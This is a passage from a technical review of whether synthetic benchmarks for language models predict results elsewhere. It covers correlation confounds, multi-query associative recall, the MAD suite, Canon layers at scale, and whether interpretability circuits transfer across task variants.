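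Common ancestry can have the same effect. Suppose that ten models are modified versions of model P and ten are modified versions of model Q. The P group averages 70 points on both a needle test and a medical exam, and the Q group averages 50 on both. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the two tests are unrelated. The variance between the groups is 10² = 100 and the variance within them is 5² = 25, so the correlation across all 20 models is

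100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

Yet the needle score doesn't help predict which P model will do best on the medical exam. Calculating the correlation within each family would show this.

Family names may not capture all the similarity between models. PhyloLM, a method by Yax and colleagues, infers models' ancestry from their outputs. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as a variant of that gene. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared PhyloLM with its own measure of how differently two models generate text. Among 30 models, pairs that differed more on the new measure had less correlated failures, even after accounting for PhyloLM's estimate of ancestry (partial ρ = −0.273). The relation is modest, but it suggests that counting families will still overstate how many independent models a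 study has.

### Weak agreement and common factors can be legitimate

Weak agreement with other benchmarks doesn't always mean that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five medical indicators that need not correlate. If bias also has components that need not correlate, two valid bias benchmarks could disagree, but neither could measure bias as a whole.

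A common factor may also be real. Zhu notes that the part of a score that follows release date includes genuine progress, because later models have better data, algorithms and training. Krakauer adds that a common factor needn't be a single ability. In some theories of human intelligence, tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills, or because developing one skill helps develop others. Factor analysis alone can't distinguish these explanations. Whichever is correct, if models that are better at retrieval are also better at everything else, agreement between a needle test and an outside test doesn't show that either one measures retrieval.

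Truong and colleagues argue that the design of two tests is also evidence of whether they measure the same thing. The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics contest, have the same format and purpose, which is a good reason to expect that they do. But a synthetic benchmark and an outside one rarely have so much in common.

### Removing general ability

Partial correlation estimates how strongly two tests would correlate among models of equal general strength. If x and y are the two tests and z is a measure of general ability, then

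r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Say a needle test and a set of questions about contracts correlate at 0.80. The needle test correlates at 0.85 with general ability and the contract questions at 0.80. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so

r(xy·z) = (0.80 − 0.68) / √(0.2775 × 0.36) = 0.12 / 0.316 = 0.38

The partial correlation is 0.38, less than half of the original 0.80. If the two tests had correlated at 0.70 instead, it would have been only 0.06. With 24 models, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.68 for the 0.38. The partial correlation formula also works with Spearman's ρ.

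*AGC-Bench* (2026) used this kind of control on a creativity factor it had found in 83 models. The factor remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so fluid reasoning alone didn't explain it.

The measure of general ability should come from benchmarks other than the two being compared. Krakauer's results show the problem with using the same benchmarks. Krakauer calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. After Krakauer removed this component from those same scores, the average correlation between the benchmarks was −0.24. Krakauer interprets the mostly negative correlations as a sign of specialised abilities that general ability had hidden.

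However, the average correlation would have been close to −0.24 anyway. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the component was almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. After that, a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on at least one other. With k benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five. Using many more benchmarks reduces this effect, and computing the component without the two benchmarks being compared avoids it.

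Advanced maths and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.59 after the removal, while school maths and graduate-level science had −0.80. When Krakauer removed only the effect of release date, all ten correlations stayed positive, and these two were 0.86 and 0.47. The first pair had the higher correlation under both methods, but the sign of the second pair's correlation depended on the method.

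Removing general ability doesn't remove every unwanted influence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness", a reference to Anthropic's Claude models, for what is left after removing general capability. This suggests that a pattern in the remaining scores can reflect who built a model. Controlling for general ability can also discard part of what the needle test is supposed to measure, if better retrieval makes models better at most tasks. Reporting the correlation both with and without the control is safer.

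Zhu proposes two checks for a new benchmark. The first removes the effect of release date from all scores, then tests whether the benchmark belongs to a factor of its own. The second tests whether several factors drawn from the other benchmarks predict its scores better than a single average does. Zhu tried both on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work. The four formed no separate factor, but several factors predicted their scores slightly better than a single average, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. Several factors also did better on the eight other benchmarks, and the result reversed under two of the four prediction methods, which fitted less well. The single average therefore missed something, but not necessarily anything specific to professional work.

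### Adding contrasts and varying the format

A simpler precaution is to include a benchmark that should not correlate strongly with the synthetic one. For a needle test, this could be short maths problems in the same answer format. If the needle test correlates at 0.80 with questions about contracts and at 0.78 with the maths problems, the first figure is little evidence that the needle test measures long-text retrieval. It would be much stronger evidence if the correlation with the maths problems were 0.40.

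Researchers can also vary the format on purpose. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) observes that an ordinary leaderboard measures one trait by one method, and proposes measuring every trait by each of several methods: a direct question, a paraphrase, another language and an assigned persona. Varying the format is easier with a synthetic benchmark than with most natural ones, because a program can turn the same hidden sentence into a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question and a request for a written explanation. If the needle test agrees with the contract questions only when both are multiple choice, the shared format is the likely cause.

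## Do small synthetic tasks predict which architecture wins at scale?

Comparing two benchmarks on existing models can reflect anything those models have in common, including their ancestry. A harder test is to rank architectures on small artificial tasks, then train large models of each design on real text and see whether the ranking holds. Because researchers train these models themselves, they can give every design the same data.

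### Multi-query associative recall

Much of this research asks whether a cheaper design can replace attention, whose cost grows with the square of the text's length. One alternative is the convolution, which mixes each token with earlier ones:

y(i) = Σ w(j) · u(i−j), summed over j ≥ 0

Here u is the input and y is the output. The weight w(j) depends only on the distance j, so it is the same for every text, whereas attention computes new weights for each text. Gated convolutions also multiply the result by a transformed copy of the input. By 2023, several gated convolutions had matched attention on a synthetic task called associative recall, in which the model reads pairs such as A 4 B 3 C 6, then a letter, and must give the number paired with it.

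Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, checked whether the tie held on real text. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large text collection, and measured perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(i))

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 11 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They also singled out the tokens a model could predict by recall. If "Tim Rice" has already appeared in a text, for example, "Rice" is easy to predict after the next "Tim". Pairs that were common in the training data didn't count, since the model could have memorised them.

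| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the gated convolutions. On the other tokens, Hyena and RWKV did slightly better than attention.

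The synthetic task had therefore missed a difference in the very skill it was supposed to measure. Arora and colleagues blamed its construction: it asked one question per input, always in the same position, and used fewer than 50 symbols. They replaced it with multi-query associative recall, which asks several questions in varying positions. A model might read

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, then A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

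and have to answer 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. The second A comes 10 places after the first and the second B comes 16 places after the first, so no single distance works for every question. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer attention models solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens using 64 numbers per token. Gated convolutions needed at least as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the sequence to exceed 90% accuracy.

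The team designed the new task after seeing the gap, so its agreement with real text isn't a successful prediction. Their next experiment is better evidence. They took a simple gated-convolution model with a perplexity of 11.01 and added attention to three layers, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity fell to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a pure attention model of similar size. When they added attention at random tokens instead, perplexity was 12.94. A lack of recall therefore seems to have caused most of the gap.

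Results on multi-query recall can still be misleading. Linear attention, an older design, adds every token to a fixed-size memory and never removes anything. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, found that it did well on this kind of synthetic task, although it is known to do poorly on language. They trained four models with a billion parameters each and estimated how much of its memory each one used at every point in a text. In the ordinary attention model, memory use dropped at the markers that separate stretches of text. It dropped less in two designs that can fade old content, and not at all in linear attention. Models with larger drops also tended to have better recall on real text. A plausible explanation is that language requires models to forget and a short list of pairs does not, but four models are too few to establish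 this.

### The MAD suite

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tried to predict performance from six tasks at once, in a suite called MAD. Three are versions of multi-query recall: the plain one, one where keys and values can be several tokens long, and one with irrelevant tokens mixed in. In the other three, the model copies a sequence while skipping irrelevant tokens, compresses a sequence into a single token's representation, or memorises a fixed table of pairs during training.

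They tested 21 architectures, each with only two blocks of layers. For every task, they varied the sequence length, the vocabulary and the amount of training data, tried a grid of training settings, and kept the best runs. They gave every architecture with a fixed-size memory the same amount of memory, because otherwise one could win just by having more.

Then they trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on the Pile. The outcome they wanted to predict was compute-optimal perplexity. A fixed amount of computation can pay for a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot, and the best balance differs between architectures. For each budget C, they therefore looked for the lowest loss

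ℓ(C) = min L(N, D), over all N and D that cost C to train

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L the loss, the logarithm of perplexity. This compares each design at its own best balance.

Average MAD scores correlated linearly with compute-optimal perplexity at every budget. The correlation was clearest across a series of increasingly elaborate versions of Hyena, where each change that raised the MAD score also lowered perplexity. Scores on the memorisation task didn't predict perplexity, probably because nearly all the designs did equally well on it.

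This is predictive evidence, but for a narrower claim than "small tasks predict scaling". The Hyena versions are related, and some of the changes, such as adding attention layers, were already known to help. The correlation was noisier across different families. Poli and colleagues also used MAD to choose which new designs to scale up, so their results are weak evidence of how often the suite would reject a design that would have done well. Which architecture wins also depends on how researchers prepare the text. When they trained models on bytes instead of words and word pieces, the attention-based Transformer fell behind designs it had competed with before.

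### Canon layers and five synthetic skills

Part 4.1 of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models*, first published in May 2025, makes the main current case for small synthetic tasks. It argues that ordinary academic comparisons, which use models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, can't separate good architectures from bad ones. Benchmark scores can shift by 2 to 4 points when only the random starting values or the order of the data changes, while the reported advantage of a new design is often about 2 points. Models of this size also guess at random on simple two-step questions, so their scores can't be used to tell which design reasons better.

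Some arithmetic shows how expensive it would be to average out this noise. Suppose that repeated runs of the same design have a standard deviation of σ = 1 point and the true difference between two designs is δ = 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16

runs of each design. At $100,000 per run, that is $1.6 million per architecture.

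Allen-Zhu instead trains models with under 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic data for one skill at a time:

| Task | Skill | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything an item depends on, in a valid order |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Memorise invented biographies |
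| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Solve multi-step arithmetic problems, using remainders after division by 23 |
| Lano | Language structure | Produce sequences that obey an ambiguous grammar |

In Depo, the links might be A→C, C→D, D→B and B→A. Two steps from A lead to D, and the model must give that answer without first writing down C. Part 4.1 leaves out associative recall, on the grounds that small, shallow models solve it too easily for it to test an architecture. Every architecture gets the same training budget, so the results show how quickly each one learns a skill. An architecture that fails might still learn the skill with more training.

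These experiments led to Canon layers, small additions that pass information between neighbouring tokens. At position t, a Canon layer calculates

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀·h(t) + w₁·h(t−1) + w₂·h(t−2) + w₃·h(t−3)

where h is the model's list of numbers for a token and each w is a list of learned weights, multiplied entry by entry. A Canon layer can therefore mark each token with the one before it, which is the first head's job in the two-head circuit for continuing repeated text. Together, the Canon layers add less than 0.2% to the parameters of the large models. On one version of Depo, a Transformer scored nearly zero at four steps. With Canon layers, it scored above 50% at eight.

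Part 4.1 also compares Transformers with linear models, whose cost grows only in proportion to the text's length. They store the text so far in a fixed-size table of numbers, S. Gated linear attention (GLA) fades the old table and adds the new token's information:

S(t) = S(t−1)·D(t) + v(t)·k(t)ᵀ

Here k is a key, v is the value to store under it, and D sets how fast each part of the table fades. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first looks up what the table already holds for the key, then writes only the correction:

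S(t) = α·S(t−1) + β·(v(t) − α·S(t−1)·k(t))·k(t)ᵀ

α sets how much to keep, and β sets how strongly to correct. GDN's update is more sophisticated than GLA's, but GLA matched GDN in the small experiments once both had Canon layers.

### The predictions at up to 8 billion parameters

In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu tested these findings with 64 training runs on real web text. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and most trained on a trillion tokens. Each design ran at its two or three best learning rates, which guards against the weak baselines that distorted the Long Range Arena. GLA5 and GDN2 are improved versions of GLA and GDN, and the three linear designs had matching memory sizes and training data. The table gives average scores on 13 standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, before and after adding Canon layers:

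| Model | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

The prediction that Canon layers improve Transformers held. The version with Canon layers won all eight comparisons between models with the same size, token budget and learning rate. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen once in 256 tries. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon version also reached the ordinary Transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad exam, with about 28% fewer training tokens. This gain was not visible at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. But the Canon version in the large runs also used fewer position-encoding components, so these runs don't show how much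 of the gain comes from the Canon layers alone.

The prediction about GLA and GDN is harder to judge. With Canon layers, the average scores of GLA5 and GDN2 were within 0.3 points of each other at every size. But at 8 billion parameters they were only 0.4 points apart without Canon layers, so the average score is weak evidence for the claim at that size. The training losses are better evidence. GLA5's loss stayed above GDN2's without Canon layers, and the two curves nearly coincided once the layers were added. On MMLU, GDN2 kept a one-point lead at 8 billion parameters.

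It's also unclear whether this was strictly a prediction. Part 4.1 added GDN in its second version, and its current version already mentions preliminary large-scale results in which GLA with Canon layers matches GDN. But the claim about Transformers was in the original paper.

Canon layers hurt performance in at least one large run, although Part 4.1 says they never do in the form those runs used. At 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba2 with Canon layers stayed 2 to 3 points below plain Mamba2 on MMLU throughout the second half of training, which Allen-Zhu calls a genuine regression. The linear models also gained less from Canon layers at larger sizes. GLA5 gained 2.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.4 at 8 billion, so these runs are a weak basis for predicting results in much larger models.

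The small experiments had also found that linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly than Transformers. The large runs couldn't test this, because nearly all the models were guessing and their scores couldn't be used to rank the designs. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Larger models may well learn the skill.

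### What the standard benchmarks missed

With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 beat both kinds of Transformer on the standard average at every size, but were much worse at using information from the prompt. In another test, Allen-Zhu spread statements of five people's birth years through unrelated Wikipedia text and asked for the first person's birth year. Without the Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99.1%. With 2,000 tokens of it, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers stayed above 97%, while the best linear model of that size scored 68.2%.

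Part 4.2 argues that standard benchmarks don't reveal linear models' weakness at retrieval because they mostly test knowledge stored in a model's parameters, where linear models are strong. Perplexity, which MAD was meant to predict, didn't reveal the weakness either. On a set of Wikipedia articles, all the linear models with 8 billion parameters had lower perplexity than the plain Transformer but retrieved birth years less reliably.

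A standard needle test also failed to reveal it, since every model scored at least 99.4% with 500 tokens of text. Allen-Zhu suggests that an artificial needle such as a "special magic number" stands out as something to retain, whereas a birth year looks like any other fact in the text.

The birth-year test comes from the same author as the theory, so tests from other sources matter. On Just Read Twice, a set of questions about short passages, the plain Transformer beat every linear model at all three sizes. At 8 billion parameters it scored 64.7, against 62.1 for the best linear model. Results were less consistent on BabiLong, which hides simple reasoning problems in irrelevant text. Both Transformers led at 8 billion parameters, but at 1.3 billion every linear model beat the plain Transformer. The linear models' weakness at retrieval so far seems real, although its size depends heavily on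 the test.

### Which test is at fault?

Allen-Zhu set out to judge the synthetic tasks against training on real text, but came to think that the synthetic tasks were closer to being the standard. They had found differences that real training missed or revealed only at great expense.

For Canon layers in Transformers, the evidence that synthetic tasks predict results at scale is convincing. The synthetic tasks showed a large gain, academic-scale runs showed none, and a bigger experiment then found one. The bigger runs used more and better data, so it's unclear whether quantity or quality made the gain visible, but the academic-scale result clearly wasn't evidence that Canon layers don't help.

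But if a tie on real text always means that the experiment was too small, no result could count against the synthetic tasks. On two-step reasoning, the large runs neither confirm nor contradict the small experiments.

We can learn little from a tie between noisy or near-random scores, but a clear reversal means that at least one test is wrong or that the two measure different abilities. In Arora and colleagues' first comparison, the models tied on the synthetic task but not on real data, because the synthetic task was too easy. The linear models won on knowledge benchmarks but lost on retrieval, which looks more like a difference between the abilities tested.

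But separating abilities makes a theory harder to refute. In Part 4.1, linear models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter, while Transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. Whichever design wins on a mixed benchmark, someone can claim that a synthetic task predicted it. Researchers can prevent this by stating beforehand which skill each outside test measures, which design should win, and at what scale the difference should appear.

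### Who tested transfer to real text

| Work | Large-scale test on real text | Who designed the outcome measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Zoology* | Yes, up to 1.4 billion parameters | The same team chose which tokens count as recall |
| MAD | Yes, up to 7 billion | Ordinary perplexity on a public text collection |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Yes, up to 8 billion | Others for the standard benchmarks, Allen-Zhu for the birth-year tests |
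| *Tasklets* | No | None |
| *CogScale* | No | None |

The successes come from a small group of researchers. Michael Poli co-wrote both *Zoology* and the MAD paper and was lead author of the original Hyena design. Allen-Zhu designed the five synthetic tasks, the Canon layers, the improved linear models and the birth-year tests, and ran both the small and large experiments. The code for the large runs is public, but the only parameters released are for the Transformers, so anyone who wants to examine the linear models must retrain them.

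Neither of the two newest suites, both released by independent groups in 2026, tests whether its results transfer to larger models. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 architectures on 16 tasks, using models with roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters. All the runs together took about 134 hours on one consumer graphics card. The paper proposes the suite for checking new designs before larger experiments, but does not test whether the suite's rankings hold in those experiments.

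The results from Zuhri and colleagues also show how a small comparison can lead researchers to credit the wrong component. They suggest that models with GDN's kind of correction do better at recall because of it. But all of those models also had a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and GLA did not. Part 4.2 suggests that this mixing could account for part of the difference. It can't account for all of it, since the Mamba models had a convolution too.

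Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026), in *CogScale*, make a stronger claim from even smaller models. They tested seven architectures with 1,000 to 100,000 parameters on 14 tasks. They argue that an architecture that fails such tasks is "highly unlikely" to reason or generalise well at a much larger scale. They recommend following up with large text datasets but don't do so.

Their own results are a reason for caution, because the ranking changed with model size. In one task, the model has to add up the marked numbers in a sequence. At 1,000 parameters, the standard Transformer ranked fifth of seven designs by average error (0.56, against 0.08 for the best). At 100,000 parameters, it ranked first of the six tested (0.04). That is a hundredfold increase in size, and a model with 8 billion parameters is another 80,000 times larger.

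## Circuits tested on other versions of the same task

The least demanding test of whether a circuit found with a synthetic benchmark transfers keeps the task the same and changes only the prompts. Researchers reword the prompts, lengthen them or change their vocabulary, then measure whether the same circuit still accounts for the model's answers.

### The indirect-object circuit where its recipe should fail

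The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small supposedly works by discarding whichever name occurs twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on sentences where this recipe shouldn't work. In one version they added "Mary was happy", so that Mary and John both occur twice. In another they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times and the recipe, if anything, favours John. The table gives the logit difference between the right and the wrong name:

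| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra Marys made the task harder for the model but hardly affected the circuit, which then performed much better than the model it is supposed to explain.

The evaluation procedure caused this. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John", and the procedure replaces anything they could read elsewhere with an average. That did no harm in the original sentences, where no other name repeats. In the new ones it hides the repeated Mary, so these heads can identify only John as the duplicate, and the circuit answers "Mary". In the full model, several of the same heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

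When Nainani and colleagues reconnected the second Mary by adding 10 connections to the original 110, the circuit's logit difference fell from 1.29 to 0.77 times the model's. For sentences with three Marys, adding 20 connections lowered it from 2.59 to 0.79 times the model's. A new search for important heads found only the same 26. So the heads generalise to the new sentences, but the algorithm does not, because it leaves out how to choose between two repeated names. Part of that choice seems to happen in an early head that favours whichever name came first.

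A circuit with a faithfulness score of 2.59 is as much a failed explanation as one that scores far below 1, because it no longer behaves like the model.

Other simplified accounts of a model can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial languages of balanced brackets and on code completion. They simplified the models' internal activity, for instance by keeping only a few dimensions or by sorting it into clusters. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on new kinds of structure than on data like the training data. They sometimes failed to generalise where the originals did, and sometimes did better than the originals.

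### Cross-variant faithfulness, step by step

Rai and colleagues turned this sort of check into a general procedure:

1. Write several versions of a task, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it.
2. Find a circuit for each version. A program estimates how much every connection between two components contributes to the right answer, averages this over the prompts and keeps the top 5% of connections.
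3. Take the circuit from version i and measure its faithfulness, f, on the test prompts of version j.
4. Compare that score with the score of version j's own circuit on the same prompts.
5. Check whether the difference is larger than chance variation in the test prompts would produce.

The quantity in step 4 is the shortfall:

Δ(i→j) = f(C(j), D(j)) − f(C(i), D(j))

where C(i) is the circuit found on version i and D(j) is the set of test prompts for version j. Both terms use the same prompts, so a version that is simply harder for every circuit doesn't look like a failed transfer.

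For step 5, they resampled a version's 200 test prompts twice, allowing repeats, and measured the gap between the same circuit's two scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the gap that 95% of the comparisons stayed within, typically about 0.056. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two versions' noise floors.

The researchers wrote 32 versions of four tasks: indirect object identification, remembering which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The two versions in a pair differ in one respect, such as the number of people, the wording or the kind of name. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using only tasks that a model could do reasonably well, which left 136 pairs.

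| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs.

One of the biggest shortfalls came from changing the position of the queried object. The prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and ends with a question about one box. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the eighth object scored 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit found on questions about the first object scored only 0.27 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own questions, but its full results give 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit showed no shortfall on questions about the first object, where it scored 1.22, so the pair counts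 as a one-way transfer.

But a score of 1.22 isn't obviously a success. The rule penalizes only shortfalls, so any circuit that overshoots passes. In the most extreme case among these results for Qwen, a circuit found on lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, almost double the full model's preference for the right answer, while the version's own circuit scored 1.11. The rule can also fail a good transfer. In one of the seven pairs listed as failing both ways, a transferred circuit scored 0.96 and the version's own circuit scored 1.08, so the transferred circuit was closer to the full model. Measuring distance from 1 would change some pairs from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

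The seven two-way failures are the paper's strongest evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, came from replacing the names in the indirect object task with "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, against 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On names, the letters circuit scored 0.60, against 0.73 for the names circuit. Across the seven pairs, the 14 transferred circuits scored between 0.39 and 0.96. They did significantly worse than the circuits they were compared with, but 11 of them scored 0.60 or more, so they still reproduced most of the behaviour. This looks more like partly overlapping mechanisms than separate ones.

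The noise floor is also too low. It accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the search for the circuit, which might have found a different circuit with another 600 prompts. The GPT-2 results suggest that the search matters a lot. On indirect object sentences with an extra clause about Mary, the circuit found on those same sentences scored 0.56, while a circuit found on ordinary sentences that name John first scored 0.89. Repeating the search several times for each version would show how many of the 86 one-way results are due to an unusually good or bad search.

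### One faithful circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, searching for a single circuit on prompts they knew involved different mechanisms. They used a dataset that was half addition and half objects in boxes. In Llama, the circuit for each of these tasks is useless for the other.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
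|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful to each task as the circuit made for that task, so its scores alone would not reveal that it covered two unrelated computations. Its connections do show this, since 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Llama has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000, more than enough for two mechanisms.

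The effect doesn't always occur. With a cruder search method, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on boxes, so it effectively performed only one of the tasks. That method still reproduced the main pattern in seven of nine combinations of task pair and model.

High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a task has a single mechanism. With templated benchmarks, researchers often pool several templates before searching for a circuit. If the model handles two of the templates differently, the search can merge both mechanisms into one circuit, which will pass a transfer test on either template.

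As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every connection separately for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores and find a circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs that had failed both ways, the two versions fell mostly into different clusters. The resulting circuits clearly divided the versions between them in four of the seven pairs, compared with two pairs under random grouping. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping, so for now the method detects only the most obvious cases.

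### Circuits that look different but do the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues made a smaller change to the prompts, varying only how common the words were. Their main task is pure copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and it must produce the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands. Testing five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three separate samples per condition gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. The search method starts with the whole model and removes each connection that barely affects the predictions.

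The circuits initially seemed to specialise. The team measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Only about 27% of the connections in the largest model's circuits appeared under all five conditions.

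To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the core of connections common to all five conditions and added the ones that were unique to one band. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = average accuracy gain on the other conditions / accuracy gain on the band itself

If the extra connections were specialised, the efficiency would be close to 0. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. In the smallest model, which was bad at the task to begin with, the efficiency was 81%. The supposedly specialised connections also varied between samples. Only about 1% of them appeared in all three samples from the same band, compared with 57% to 82% of the core connections.

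In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked. The likely explanation is that the model has several interchangeable routes for the same information, so the search has to pick among them and small differences in the data tip the choice. (Researchers had already found in toy models that many different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.)

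A slight advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 accuracy points remained for a circuit's own band. It disappeared when the team replaced disabled activity with zeros, which they take as a sign that the advantage came from the original ablation method. But using zeros also reduced the three largest models' accuracy nearly to chance, so there was little left to compare.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the model's internal state at the final position between prompts. In the four larger models, the answer matched the prompt that the swapped-in state came from at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts were from the same band. But they made the swap at or near the last layer, after the model had done most of its computation, so the result shows only that answers end up in the same format across bands. The model could have reached them in different ways.

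To check that their method could have detected a difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling most of the attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, and disabling the feed-forward networks in the same layers did the reverse, so the two rules depended on different parts of the model.

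The team then ran its usual analysis on these six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and connections unique to one rule gave no benefit on the other (transfer efficiency of −0.06). A circuit used on the wrong rule chose correctly between the two rules' answers 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

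The analysis can therefore tell apart two mechanisms as different as copying and memory, but two variations on copying would be harder to distinguish. The team also repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, and found transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% between the three bands it could match for word length.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Researchers call the connections in a circuit edges, and they can test a circuit made of edges in two ways. Suppose a circuit includes 3 of an attention head's 200 outgoing edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps those 3 and disables the other 197. Source-level evaluation keeps all 200, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

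Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation on the core of edges common to all five conditions. In the largest model, the core answered about 12% of prompts correctly at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. Source-level evaluation can make a circuit that lacks most of what it needs look almost complete, because it puts the missing edges back. The core is deliberately incomplete, and complete circuits have less to gain.

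Source-level evaluation can also make a transfer test meaningless. It treats two circuits with the same components as identical, even if the edges between those components differ, so both get the same score on any data. Rai and colleagues kept only the selected edges, so this can't be why their circuits often failed to transfer fully.

### Do the two papers conflict?

One paper concludes that a single task can involve several mechanisms, and the other that circuits which look different can do the same thing. These claims are compatible, because the first is based on circuits that do worse on other versions of the task, while the second means that different edges alone don't show that the mechanisms differ.

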